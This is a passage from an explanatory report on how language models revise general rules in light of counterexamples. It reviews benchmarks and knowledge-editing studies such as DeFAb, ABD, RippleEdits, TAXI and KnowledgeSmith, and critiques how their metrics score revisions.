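An amendment also has to cover the right cases. Suppose a theory predicts that birds fly, and someone observes a penguin that doesn't. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, compare three possible exceptions:

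| Exception added to the rule | The observed penguin | Another penguin | Other birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| This penguin | Prediction withdrawn | Still predicted to fly | Still predicted to fly |
| All penguins | Prediction withdrawn | Prediction withdrawn | Still predicted to fly |
| All birds | Prediction withdrawn | Prediction withdrawn | Predictions lost |

All three remove the conflict with the observation, but only the second gets every case right. Observing one penguin isn't enough to show this, because that bird might have had a broken wing, so the reasoner also needs to know something about penguins in general. "All mammals except the platypus bear live young" has the same fault as the first row, because echidnas also lay eggs.

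DeFAb turns such problems into tasks that a program can check, using the Gene Ontology, a curated database of what genes do. Each task supplies a small theory made of facts and default rules. In the revision tasks, an observation challenges one prediction, q, and the model must add an exception. If E is the set of predictions before the change and E′ the set afterwards, the change has to meet two conditions:

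- q is not in E′
- everything else in E is still in E′

These conditions rule out exempting all birds but allow an exception for one penguin. Cooper and colleagues found that simple mechanical repairs solved all 336 of their evaluation tasks. Of these, 36 were revisions and the rest required a missing fact or rule. The researchers tested six models on the same tasks with both direct and more structured prompts.

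| Model | Correct, direct prompt | Correct, structured prompt | Main kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 | Unusable answer |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 | Unusable answer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 273 | 38 | Unusable answer |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 205 | 99 | Ran out of space |

Of the 1,054 failures, 652 broke the required format or didn't supply a usable change, and 366 reached the length limit. Only 36 were well-formed answers that didn't do what the task required. No usable revision damaged a prediction that should have survived. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and the perfect scores don't show that a model can choose the right scope.

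Cooper and colleagues have designed a stricter version that adds other cases to each task, some of which should share the exception. If W contains q and the predictions about those cases, the change must remove exactly W:

E \ E′ = W

A model would then have to exempt all penguins and no other birds. These tasks were still unfinished as of late October 2026, so there were no model scores. Both versions use default rules, and neither requires the model to judge whether a universal claim is false.

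### One exception rule for several worlds

Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, did test whether an exception carries over to new cases. Each of his 600 problems describes several miniature worlds of about ten objects, which have properties and stand in relations to one another. A rule with a built-in escape clause applies in all of them:

∀x(φ(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → ψ(x))

Under a rule of this form, any object that meets condition φ also meets condition ψ, unless it is abnormal (Ab). For example, the rule might be that any object linked to something with property P must have property Q. Some objects break the rule, and the model must write a single definition of "abnormal" that excuses them in every world. The definition may not name individual objects, such as "this penguin".

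Calling everything abnormal always works, just as exempting all birds does, so Batzoglou also counted surplus exceptions, the objects a model's definition exempts beyond the minimum needed. He then applied the same definition to five worlds the model hadn't seen. The table gives results for six of the eleven models, as they were in early 2026. Surplus exceptions are averages per world, counting only the definitions that worked there.

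| Model | Worked in the worlds shown | Worked in new worlds | Surplus exceptions, worlds shown | Surplus exceptions, new worlds | Average length in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
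| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.04 | 4.01 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the smallest possible number of exceptions in the worlds it was given, but its definitions were several times longer than the other models' and mostly failed in new worlds. They described the particular objects in those original worlds, much as one might exempt a single penguin by giving its height, weight and location. Across all the models, definitions longer than the one used to construct the problem also worked in new worlds 28% of the time, compared with 85% for definitions of the same length or shorter.

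The shorter definitions had a milder form of the opposite fault. They usually exempted at least one object more than the minimum in each world, and about one more than that in new worlds. The minimum is a demanding standard because Batzoglou's program could choose the exceptions separately in each world, and sometimes no single definition can match it.

Missing information made failures more common. When the problem gave every fact, Opus 4.6's definitions worked in new worlds 87% of the time. When some facts were missing and the definition had to work whatever those facts turned out to be, the rate fell to 49%.

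ABD therefore shows that strong models from early 2026 could nearly always amend a rule to fit the exceptions in front of them, but often got the scope wrong. It doesn't show whether they would have recognized that the rule needed amending, because the prompt included both that information and the escape clause.

### Reacting to failures without finding the richer rule

Before amending a rule, a reasoner has to decide whether an apparent exception is an error, an isolated exception, or a sign that the rule is of the wrong kind. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with 16 numbered positions, each labelled 0 or 1. At first the learner considers only simple rules, which assign 1 to every position from some starting point upwards. Richer rules also have an upper limit, above which the labels return to 0. Random errors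 flip 8% of the labels.

In one example, the observations fit the rule "1 from position 4 upwards", except that position 15 was labelled 0 both times it appeared. Position 16 had not appeared yet. The zeros could be errors, position 15 could be an isolated exception, or the ones could stop at 14. An exact calculation gives a probability of 0.71 that the ones stop at 14 and 0.21 that position 15 is an isolated exception. These two explanations imply different labels for position 16, much as "except the platypus" and "except the monotremes" have different implications for echidnas.

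The learner can carry on as before, record an exception for one position, wait for another observation, or pay to consider richer rules. Considering richer rules is better than recording exceptions when

n × g × H > c_E − c_P

where n is the number of positions that the richer rule would correct and the recorded exceptions would miss, g is the expected loss per round from each of them, and H is the number of rounds left. The right-hand side is the difference in price between the two actions. With three such positions, a loss of 0.1 for each and 20 rounds left, the gain is 6, which justifies paying an extra 3.5. With ten rounds left the gain is only 3, and the learner should just record the exceptions. Keeping a simple rule with a few exceptions can therefore be sensible even when a better rule probably exists.

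Li and colleagues tested 13 versions of three language models with 7 or 8 billion weights (OLMo 3 Instruct, OLMo 3 Think and Tülu 3), taken from successive stages of training. They compared the models' predictions and decisions at points where the ideal policy would choose to consider richer rules. At 53 to 65% of these points, the predictions had moved towards the labels that the richer rule implies. Yet ten of the 13 versions never chose to consider richer rules there. The choices stayed the same even when the prompt listed the failures and showed where they had recurred.

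The language models' predictions didn't follow the richer rule either, though they did change in response to the failures that rule would explain. A learner that had worked out the upper limit would change its predictions only above it. The models also changed theirs well below the limit, with no jump at the limit. A learner that knows only the simple rules behaves in much the same way, because it explains the failures by supposing that the starting point has moved.

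Extended reasoning helped with only part of the decision. When the prompt stated how much the learner would gain per round from considering richer rules, most models became more likely to consider them but ignored the price of doing so and the number of rounds left. Qwen 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think weighed all three almost exactly as they should once they could reason first. But when Qwen had only the observations, it failed to estimate the gain even with reasoning, and moved towards recording exceptions or waiting.

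These are small models. A version with 32 billion weights did no better from the observations alone, but Li and colleagues didn't test the leading models of 2026. They also asked the models for predictions and actions, but never whether the simple rule was true.

The task is learnable. Small networks that Li and colleagues trained on it from scratch came close to the ideal policy, even when the training rewarded only their results and never showed them the right action. In another experiment, they took networks that had learned to predict the labels and kept training them without any examples of richer rules. The networks then behaved as if such rules had a prior probability of less than one in ten million, down from one in four. Evidence for an upper limit was still detectable in their internal states, and 200 to 600 steps of the original training restored the old behavior.

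## What else changes when one fact is edited

In most of the experiments so far, the exception was only in the prompt, so it was gone once the conversation ended. A developer who wants a correction to last can edit the model's weights instead. Editing methods usually change the fact itself, with success rates above 90% according to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They have more trouble with other facts, because some must change for the model to stay consistent and most should stay as they are.

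### Six tests around one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces the RippleEdits benchmark to measure both. The paper's main example adds Nicholas Carminowe as a sibling of the musician Prince.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Draw conclusions that follow from the relation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
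| Compositionality I | Combine the new fact with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Combine it with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer under another name | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Keep other correct answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
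| Relation specificity | Leave the subject's other facts alone | Prince's mother is the same |

The last example is ambiguous. Cohen and colleagues, in describing how they built the tests, use the logical rule that full siblings share a mother. But Prince and Carminowe might be half-brothers, or the record of one mother might be wrong, and the edit leaves both possibilities open.

The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Cohen and colleagues took 2,000 facts that had recently changed, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. The recent facts were true and probably new to the models. They made the others false by replacing the object with another of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. They wrote sentence templates and logical rules for 54 relations, from which a program generated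 roughly 19 to 27 test queries per edit.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the weights that seem to store a fact, MEMIT extends this to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a local edit. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, which have between 1.5 and 20 billion weights and are now outdated. The study scored only successful edits, and only queries for which the model already had the underlying facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

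Average scores ranged from 38% to 66%. Models passed the alias test at least 87% of the time in every setting, but did much worse on the other tests. The table gives results for GPT-2, averaged over the three sets of facts.

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
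| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

Popular subjects made logical generalization harder. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because many other facts depend on a popular entity.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. On random facts, LLaMA scored 82.5% this way, up from 48.7% with ROME. GPT-3, which they could test only this way, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three sets. But it got only about a third of the logical generalization queries right for recent and popular facts, and it often declined to answer them. Later prompting methods have improved on this approach.

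When the edited model failed a query, it usually didn't repeat its old answer. Of 200 failures by LLaMA after a ROME edit, about 20% repeated the old answer, 45% were evasions such as "unknown", and the rest were new wrong answers. So if an edited model stops saying that all mammals bear live young, an experimenter should check that the edit hasn't just made its answers about mammals unreliable.

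The benchmark *MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on questions that chain several facts together. One item, reproduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), makes the music producer Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and moves India's capital to Taloga. When asked for the capital of Pearlman's country, the model should then answer Taloga instead of Washington. *MQuAKE* words each question in three ways and gives credit if the model gets any of them right, which is one reason to read its scores with care. Another is that, according to *DeepEdit* (2024), 998 of the benchmark's answers in a widely used set of 3,000 items are made wrong by edits from other items when a method can draw on all the edits together.

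### No test of the general claim

None of the six RippleEdits criteria tests upward propagation, from an edited fact to a general claim. Every query is about a named entity, such as Prince or Paisley Park Records. Logical generalization comes closest because it relies on general rules like "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling", but it only tests whether the model applies the rule to a new case, not whether the model would give it up.

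Suppose a model's answers describe the platypus as bearing live young, and a developer edits the model so that they describe it as laying eggs. The edited model could then give the same answer for the duckbill and for the animal on Australia's 20-cent coin, while its other answers about the platypus stay the same. It would pass all the relevant tests and could still answer that all mammals bear live young. *MQuAKE*'s chains would also miss this error, because they lead from one particular fact to another.

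### Why some facts change together

Qin and colleagues asked why editing one fact changes some related facts and not others. They propose that facts change together when they depend on the same weights in the same way. They measured this dependence with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability has one number per weight, which is how fast the probability would rise if that weight increased slightly.

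Let q₁ and a₁ be the question and original answer for the fact to be edited (Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of: the United States), and q₂ and a₂ those for a related fact (DiCaprio speaks: English). Then

g₁ = ∇P(a₁ | q₁), g₂ = ∇P(a₂ | q₂)

GradSim = cos(g₁, g₂)

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The idea makes sense mathematically. If training moves the weights by a small step η along g₁, the probability of a₂ changes by about

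η(g₁ · g₂) = η|g₁||g₂| cos(g₁, g₂)

A real edit takes larger steps and trains a new answer, so this is only a rough guide.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT and compared GradSim with performance on the RippleEdits queries whose answers should change. The correlation was as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation on queries whose answers should stay the same.

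After an edit made models name Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship, they also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the sentence and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to output "Syria", and the gradient for that answer was closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" was. In a Chinese–English model, edits in one language seldom carried over to the other, and the gradient similarity (GradSim) between the two was near zero. A high GradSim therefore means that the probabilities of two answers will change together, whether or not they should.

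Later work suggests that gradients are a weaker guide. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared GradSim with a simpler measure, the cosine between the hidden states that two facts produce at one middle layer before any edit. They tested both measures on 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, with five editing methods. GradSim's correlation with the size of the side effects ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 and was lowest on Llama 3, the newest model. The hidden-state measure's correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. Baser and colleagues measured how far any answer moved, while Qin and colleagues measured gains for the correct one, and the two studies used different kinds of correlation, so this isn't a straight replication.

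None of these experiments computed either measure for a platypus fact and a rule about mammals, but we can work out what GradSim should be. Let g₁ be the gradient for "the platypus lays eggs" and g₂ the gradient for answering yes to "Do all mammals bear live young?" An edit that raises the probability of the statement should lower the probability of the yes, which by the approximation above requires a negative cosine between g₁ and g₂. If the cosine is near zero, the model accepts the counterexample but barely revises the rule, which is the failure this report describes. If it is positive, perhaps because both sentences are about mammals and their young, the edit makes the model slightly surer of the rule.

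Even a negative cosine might reflect the wrong kind of change. An edit could make "lays eggs" more likely after any mention of a mammal. The model would then drop the rule but also start saying that dogs lay eggs. The negation result suggests that gradients depend more on shared words and subjects than on logic, so gradient updates alone are unlikely to avoid this error.

### A Bayesian reasoner as the standard

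RippleEdits covers changes that must follow from an edit, but many consequences are only probable. For example, someone who turns out to have studied architecture is more likely to be an architect. To score these consequences too, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right probability for every fact.

The training corpus used names and facts from Wikidata, with ten relations linked in five pairs. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and where they were born affects their likely citizenship. Each fact had ten sentences, at least six of which gave the main answer, while the others could be wrong. Other sentences called a claim true or false, or combined claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus had 204 million tokens covering 100,000 facts. A small model with 83 million weights, trained from scratch on this text,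 memorized more than 90% of the facts.

A Bayesian reasoner learned from the same sentences by counting. If N sentences fill in a relation for some person, and n of them name a particular one of K possible objects, the probability of that object is

(n + 1)/(N + K)

With only two possible objects, this is Laplace's rule from the first section. For an occupation, the reasoner averages over the places where the person might have studied:

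P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that someone attended a certain university, and 60% of its graduates are politicians. The probability that this person is a politician is then at least 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, whatever probability the model assigned before the edit.

In one of the 5,000 tests that Hase and colleagues ran, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model didn't make this change. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the reasoner's, for edits that should have changed the dependent answer.

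| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same person | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another person | 91% | 90% |
| A different relation for another person | 98% | 98% |

The edits changed the facts they targeted and had little effect on facts about other people, but they almost never changed the fact that depended on them. They also didn't carry over to the same fact in another form. The edited model gave a high probability to Coates's new university, but didn't give a similarly high probability to the sentence stating that this claim was true. Those two probabilities should be equal, but they differed by 0.38 on average before the edits and by 0.53 afterwards.

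The model was tiny, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They also used only one editing method, a form of fine-tuning similar to ROME. The model had apparently never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so its problems with logic predated the edits.

This experiment doesn't test upward propagation either, because its general regularities are statistical. One graduate with a different career doesn't refute a claim about the share of a university's graduates who go into politics.

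Hase and colleagues discuss the universal claim "all ravens are black" as a puzzle about evidence. How much a new observation should raise someone's confidence in the claim depends on how many objects they think are still unseen, so two reasonable people can respond differently. But a green raven refutes the claim regardless of that estimate. This makes a counterexample easier to score than many other edits. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, for instance, it is unclear whose nationality should change.

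### Whether training teaches a model to revise

Hase and colleagues also argue that we should expect results like these. If a language model has coherent beliefs, some setting of its weights should represent those beliefs after a proper revision. Editing looks for that setting by taking a few more steps of next-token prediction, which is how the model first learned from a fixed body of text. Training on human ratings used fixed labels too. At no stage did the model have to adjust its older beliefs to fit a new fact, so it had no reason to learn a process of revision, and more next-token prediction is unlikely to set one off.

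However, models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from sources that have proved informative, which looks like a basic form of weighing evidence.

The argument is also much stronger for weights than for prompts. Newspapers print corrections and mathematicians withdraw conjectures, so a model that predicts such text well has to learn what people say after a correction, and it can use that when a correction appears in its prompt. This fits the success of "Imagine that" prompts in RippleEdits. But learning to predict retractions doesn't teach the model to rearrange its own weights when someone trains it on a new sentence.

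Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An edit trains the model to reproduce a sentence, but many different settings of the weights reproduce it equally well and differ in the model's other outputs. After the platypus edit, one setting could produce the claim that all mammals bear live young, and another could produce its denial. The edit's training text fits both equally well, so the outcome depends on the model's state before the edit and on details of the editing method.

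Their experiments are more encouraging. They applied older editing methods to recent models and asked complex questions as a user would ask a chatbot. A large share of the answers used the new fact correctly, and more capable models did better. Earlier tests had mostly checked how a model finished a sentence such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", which leaves no room for reasoning. When a model can write out its reasoning, the edit only has to change one fact, because the model can combine that fact with others as it answers.

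The low scores on RippleEdits and on Hase and colleagues' test are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model will answer when it has room to reason. It is less clear that reasoning would lead the model to revise a universal claim. A question about the capital of Lou Pearlman's country identifies the fact to look up by naming Pearlman, but "Do all mammals bear live young?" doesn't mention the platypus. The model has to search for exceptions unprompted and find the right animal among thousands. It could easily do that for the platypus, so a much better test would use an obscure species that the model learned about from a single edit.

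### Damage to facts that should stay the same

Newer models still suffer side effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, a September 2026 paper, mapped 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities in a graph called FACTPROP. Two facts are neighbors if they share an entity. The researchers fine-tuned four recent models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, on false facts such as "the capital of France is Lyon", then retested facts up to five steps away. Their main measure is the flip rate:

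flip rate = correct answers that became wrong / answers that were correct before

Across about 139,000 pairs of an edited fact and a nearby one, 36% of the answers flipped. The rate was 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma-4-31B. Similar names explained very little of the flipping. Answers flipped in 64% of the pairs with nearly identical names, but those pairs made up less than 1% of the total.

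A fact's popularity mattered more. Zhang and colleagues call a fact popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. All four models were more likely to lose popular facts than rare ones. Edits to popular facts also tended to do wider damage, though the pattern was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B. Cohen and colleagues, who defined popularity differently, had found that models had the most trouble updating an edit's logical consequences when its subject was popular. Together, the two results suggest that editing may disturb well-connected facts that should stay the same and fail to update those that should change.

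Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by making the model keep its original answers to a small set of popular questions while it learned the new fact. In one comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, this lowered the average share of answers that flipped from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting random facts instead lowered it only to 74.7%.

The flip rate counts every change from the original answer as an error. It doesn't measure whether the answers that should have changed did, and the paper's term "error propagation" doesn't mean that one claim changes because another implies it. Without any protection, the rate on Qwen3.5-9B was 94% one step from the edit and still 75% five steps away. That slow decline looks more like broad damage from training than like consequences spreading from fact to fact, although Zhang and colleagues did check for general collapse with 50 unrelated questions.

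Editing one fact can also damage others that have no visible connection to it. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that edits mostly disturb facts that the model represents similarly to the edited one, whether or not they share an entity. Even the best method of the time badly affected 16.5% of unrelated facts.

An edit is especially likely to change what a model says about other facts involving the same subject. When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models a different question about the edited subject, the models preferred the edited answer 70 to 75% of the time. An edit to how the platypus reproduces might therefore change what the model says about its class. If the model no longer calls the platypus a mammal, "all mammals bear live young" and "the platypus lays eggs" stop contradicting each other, but only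 as an unintended side effect of the edit. A test of upward propagation should therefore recheck the animal's class after the edit.

### Editing the neighbors as well

One remedy is to plan for the consequences before making the edit. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (June 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues first measured five existing editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. They argue that both effects come from a single change to the weights, so a method has to deal with them together.

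Their own method starts by drawing up two lists for each edit: facts that should change with it, which it derives from logical rules, and facts that should stay. Inside the model, a layer with weights W receives a vector kᵢ for fact i and produces the output Wkᵢ. The method looks for a new output vᵢ for the edited fact and for every fact on the first list by minimizing

Σ −log P(new answerᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

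The first term rewards the new answers. The second penalizes large changes, especially when a fact's input resembles the input of a fact that should stay the same (dᵢ measures the resemblance). The third keeps the outputs for two facts close together if their inputs are close (sᵢⱼ is larger for closer inputs), because one set of weights can't easily send similar inputs to very different outputs. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. If the planned outputs still fail to produce the intended answers, the method doesn't make the edit, which happened for about 4% of requests on Llama 3.

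The table compares it with three other methods on Llama 3, using 839 edits to popular facts from RippleEdits.

| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 36.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| SAKE | 99.1% | 62.5% | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| Joint neighborhood optimization | 96.2% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

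The gains come with a slight increase in failed edits. Both penalties matter, since relation specificity fell by 16 points without the second term and logical generalization fell by 11 points without the third. The models had at most 8 billion weights and were small and old by 2026 standards.

The other methods also received the lists, as extra facts to edit, so the comparison is fair. But the scores are weaker evidence that consequences spread by themselves, because the method works out many of them in advance and writes them in with the edit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee the right change in facts that aren't on it, and that holding some facts back would make a stronger test. Their lists contain particular facts, so to correct a rule about mammals this way, the developer would have to know that the platypus refutes it and add the corrected rule to the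 list, which is close to editing the rule directly.

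## Edits to instances, categories and rules

Researchers have also edited categories and rules directly and then checked whether particular cases change to match. In these experiments, a change to a general claim has to carry over to particular cases, for example from mammals to the platypus. With a counterexample, a particular case has to change the general claim, and a scoring method that doesn't allow for this can count a correct revision as damage.

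### From a category to its members

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) moved familiar things into new categories and tested whether a model then gave them the new category's properties. One edit turns the Siamese from a cat into a dog. The model must then choose whether a Siamese's sound is "bark", "chirp", "meow" or "moo", and the correct answer is now "bark".

The benchmark has 976 edits of this kind, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. Let P be the properties of the old category and P* those of the new one. Powell and colleagues scored two groups of properties separately:

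- **Consistency** is accuracy on P* \ P, the properties that only the new category has. Dogs bark and cats don't.
- **Invariance** is accuracy on P* ∩ P, the properties that both categories share. Cats and dogs both have fur.

The researchers edited Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, in three ways: fine-tuning, ROME, and adding a sentence to the prompt ("Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog"). They also asked 19 people 100 questions each.

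| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | "Imagine" prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | |
| Consistency | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Invariance | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model named the new category almost every time, but its answers about the properties that should have changed were no better than guessing (about 25%). ROME did better, even though its consistency score includes the 22% of edits that failed. People were nearly twice as consistent as the best method, but they had some extra help from instructions explaining that a thing inherits its category's properties, with the example of a parrot that is a kind of fish.

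TAXI counts an answer as correct only if the reclassified thing takes on the new category's property. But a Siamese that is a dog might still meow, which would refute "all dogs bark". This is an odd way to read a question about an imaginary Siamese, and the human participants mostly gave the expected answers, but it is more reasonable for real categories, which have exceptions. TAXI's properties for birds include "can fly", so the same scoring applied to a penguin would require the model to say that penguins fly. A model told that the platypus is a mammal would have to say that it bears live young. A high consistency score therefore shows that a model applies general claims to new members of a category, but a model that holds those claims too firmly could also get a high score.

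Other studies edit the general statement itself. In *RuleEdit*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) changed rules, such as the penalty for a given level of alcohol in a driver's breath, then asked about individual cases. On Llama-2-7B, the editing method GRACE scored 94.0% on the edited rule in its original wording but 2.2% on the cases that fall under it. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that editing a concept's definition can distort what a model says about the concept's instances. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues found that models struggled to reason about related concepts after such an edit.

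Editing methods thus have trouble even with downward propagation. None of these studies edits an instance and then asks whether the rule still holds.

### Edits at three levels

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made changes at several levels of generality in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They arranged questions about a subject in a tree, with broad questions at the root, narrower ones in the middle and specific ones at the leaves. They then changed the model at one level, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. They used an editing method, AlphaEdit, and an unlearning method, ReLearn. Unlearning normally makes a model forget something, but here they used it to replace a fact, as an edit does.

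They defined three measures of what goes wrong:

- **Over-spreading** is the average change in the model's answers to related questions.
- **Under-spreading** is the share of related questions that still get the old answer.
- **Conflict rate** is the share of questions on which the model supports two incompatible statements, such as that Paris is the capital of France and, in another context, of Germany.

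The conflict rate is the measure closest to the failure with the platypus. It is roughly 22 to 30% in the charts of the 2026 conference version of *KnowledgeSmith*. But the conflicts Luo and colleagues describe are between two versions of one fact, such as 1953 and 1955 as the year DNA's double helix was discovered, rather than between a rule and an exception.

All the tree's questions in a subject depend on a single fact, and the levels differ in how detailed the questions are, so the tree doesn't contain rules and instances either. In biology, the root question is "What is the DNA double helix?" and one leaf question is about its influence on genetics research. The question of when scientists discovered the double helix is a leaf in one place and a root in another.

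*KnowledgeSmith* reports in its introduction that edits over-spread most at the higher levels, but in its results section that they over-spread most at the lower levels. The appendix doesn't resolve this contradiction because it breaks down accuracy by level, but not over-spreading.

The way Luo and colleagues calculated over-spreading is a more serious problem. Their formal definition compares answers before and after the change. In practice, they used accuracy on multi-hop questions, which link the edited fact to others:

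over-spreading after an edit = 1 − multi-hop accuracy

under-spreading after unlearning = multi-hop accuracy

The list of questions whose answers should change includes the multi-hop questions. If an edit fails to reach a linked fact, the model wrongly answers the multi-hop question that depends on that fact, and the formula counts the error as the edit spreading too far when it did not spread far enough.

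The formulas also account for part of the contrast Luo and colleagues report, in which editing spreads too far and unlearning does not spread far enough. If both methods left multi-hop accuracy at 75%, the formulas would give 25% over-spreading for editing and 75% under-spreading for unlearning. The charts in the 2026 version fit this pattern, with over-spreading on a scale from 18 to 28% and under-spreading on one from 72 to 82%. Whichever statement about the levels is correct, these figures provide little evidence of how far a change spreads.

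Luo and colleagues also report a lower ceiling for edits at the root than at the leaves, where they describe accuracy as nearly perfect. They attribute this to the number of other facts that have to change along with a root. However, their chart of these ceilings runs only from 20 to 23.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A second experiment, with the older method MEND, gave clearer results. Averaged over four subjects and five amounts of training data, accuracy was 27.6% at the root, 25.9% at the intermediate level and 35.0% at the leaves. Accuracy was highest at the leaves in 19 of the 20 comparisons and lowest at the intermediate level in 17. Leaves therefore seem easier to edit, but the evidence that roots are hardest is weak.

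Some edits with AlphaEdit broke the model. Mistral's model with 24 billion weights answered about 73% of unrelated questions correctly after training on one example, but only 23 to 26% after training on ten. Several of the edited models then had identical scores, such as 54.17% in economics, as would happen if they chose the same letter every time.

### When the right revision counts as damage

The measures in *KnowledgeSmith* are based on the assumption that human learners expect a change at the root to affect everything below it and a change at a leaf to affect only that leaf. Luo and colleagues did not test this assumption on people.

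The premise is sensible for ordinary facts but fails for an instance that refutes a rule. If a textbook corrects the year in which scientists discovered the double helix, nothing else about molecular biology has to change. Luo and colleagues open with an example that fits the premise less well, the reclassification of Pluto as a dwarf planet. They point out that this change to one object led to changes across textbooks and curricula. It also made the general statement that the Sun has nine planets false.

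The platypus shows how a score could go wrong. Imagine a model that wrongly believes that the platypus bears live young and also that all mammals do. A developer edits it so that it says the platypus lays eggs. An experimenter then repeats ten related questions and compares the answers with those from before the edit. Using the formal definition of over-spreading, with d = 1 for a changed answer and d = 0 for an unchanged one, the score is

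(1/10) Σ d(answer before, answer after)

The table compares three possible results of the edit.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all species of mammal bear live young? (before: yes) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do dogs bear live young? (before: yes) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eight others, such as whether the platypus has fur | No change | No change | No change |
| Over-spreading | 0% | 10% | 10% |
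| Answers consistent with the edit and correct | No | Yes | No |

Model A gets a perfect score even though it accepted the counterexample and kept the rule. Model B made the one revision the edit requires, but it scores as badly as Model C, which now outputs that dogs do not bear live young. An experimenter who chose an editing method by this score would choose the one that fails to revise the rule.

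The same confusion can enter the training. In *KnowledgeSmith*'s general description, an editing method looks for weights θ′ that minimize

L(task) + λ₁L(preserve) + λ₂R(θ′, θ)

L(task) is high if the model doesn't give the new answers, L(preserve) is high if its other answers change, and R is high if the new weights are far from the old weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among these three terms.

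Suppose the developer includes the model's answer to "Do all mammals bear live young?" among the answers to preserve. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 before the edit, and a proper revision would lower it to 0.02, then L(preserve) would penalize this drop, which is almost the largest possible, and training would push the model to keep the refuted rule.

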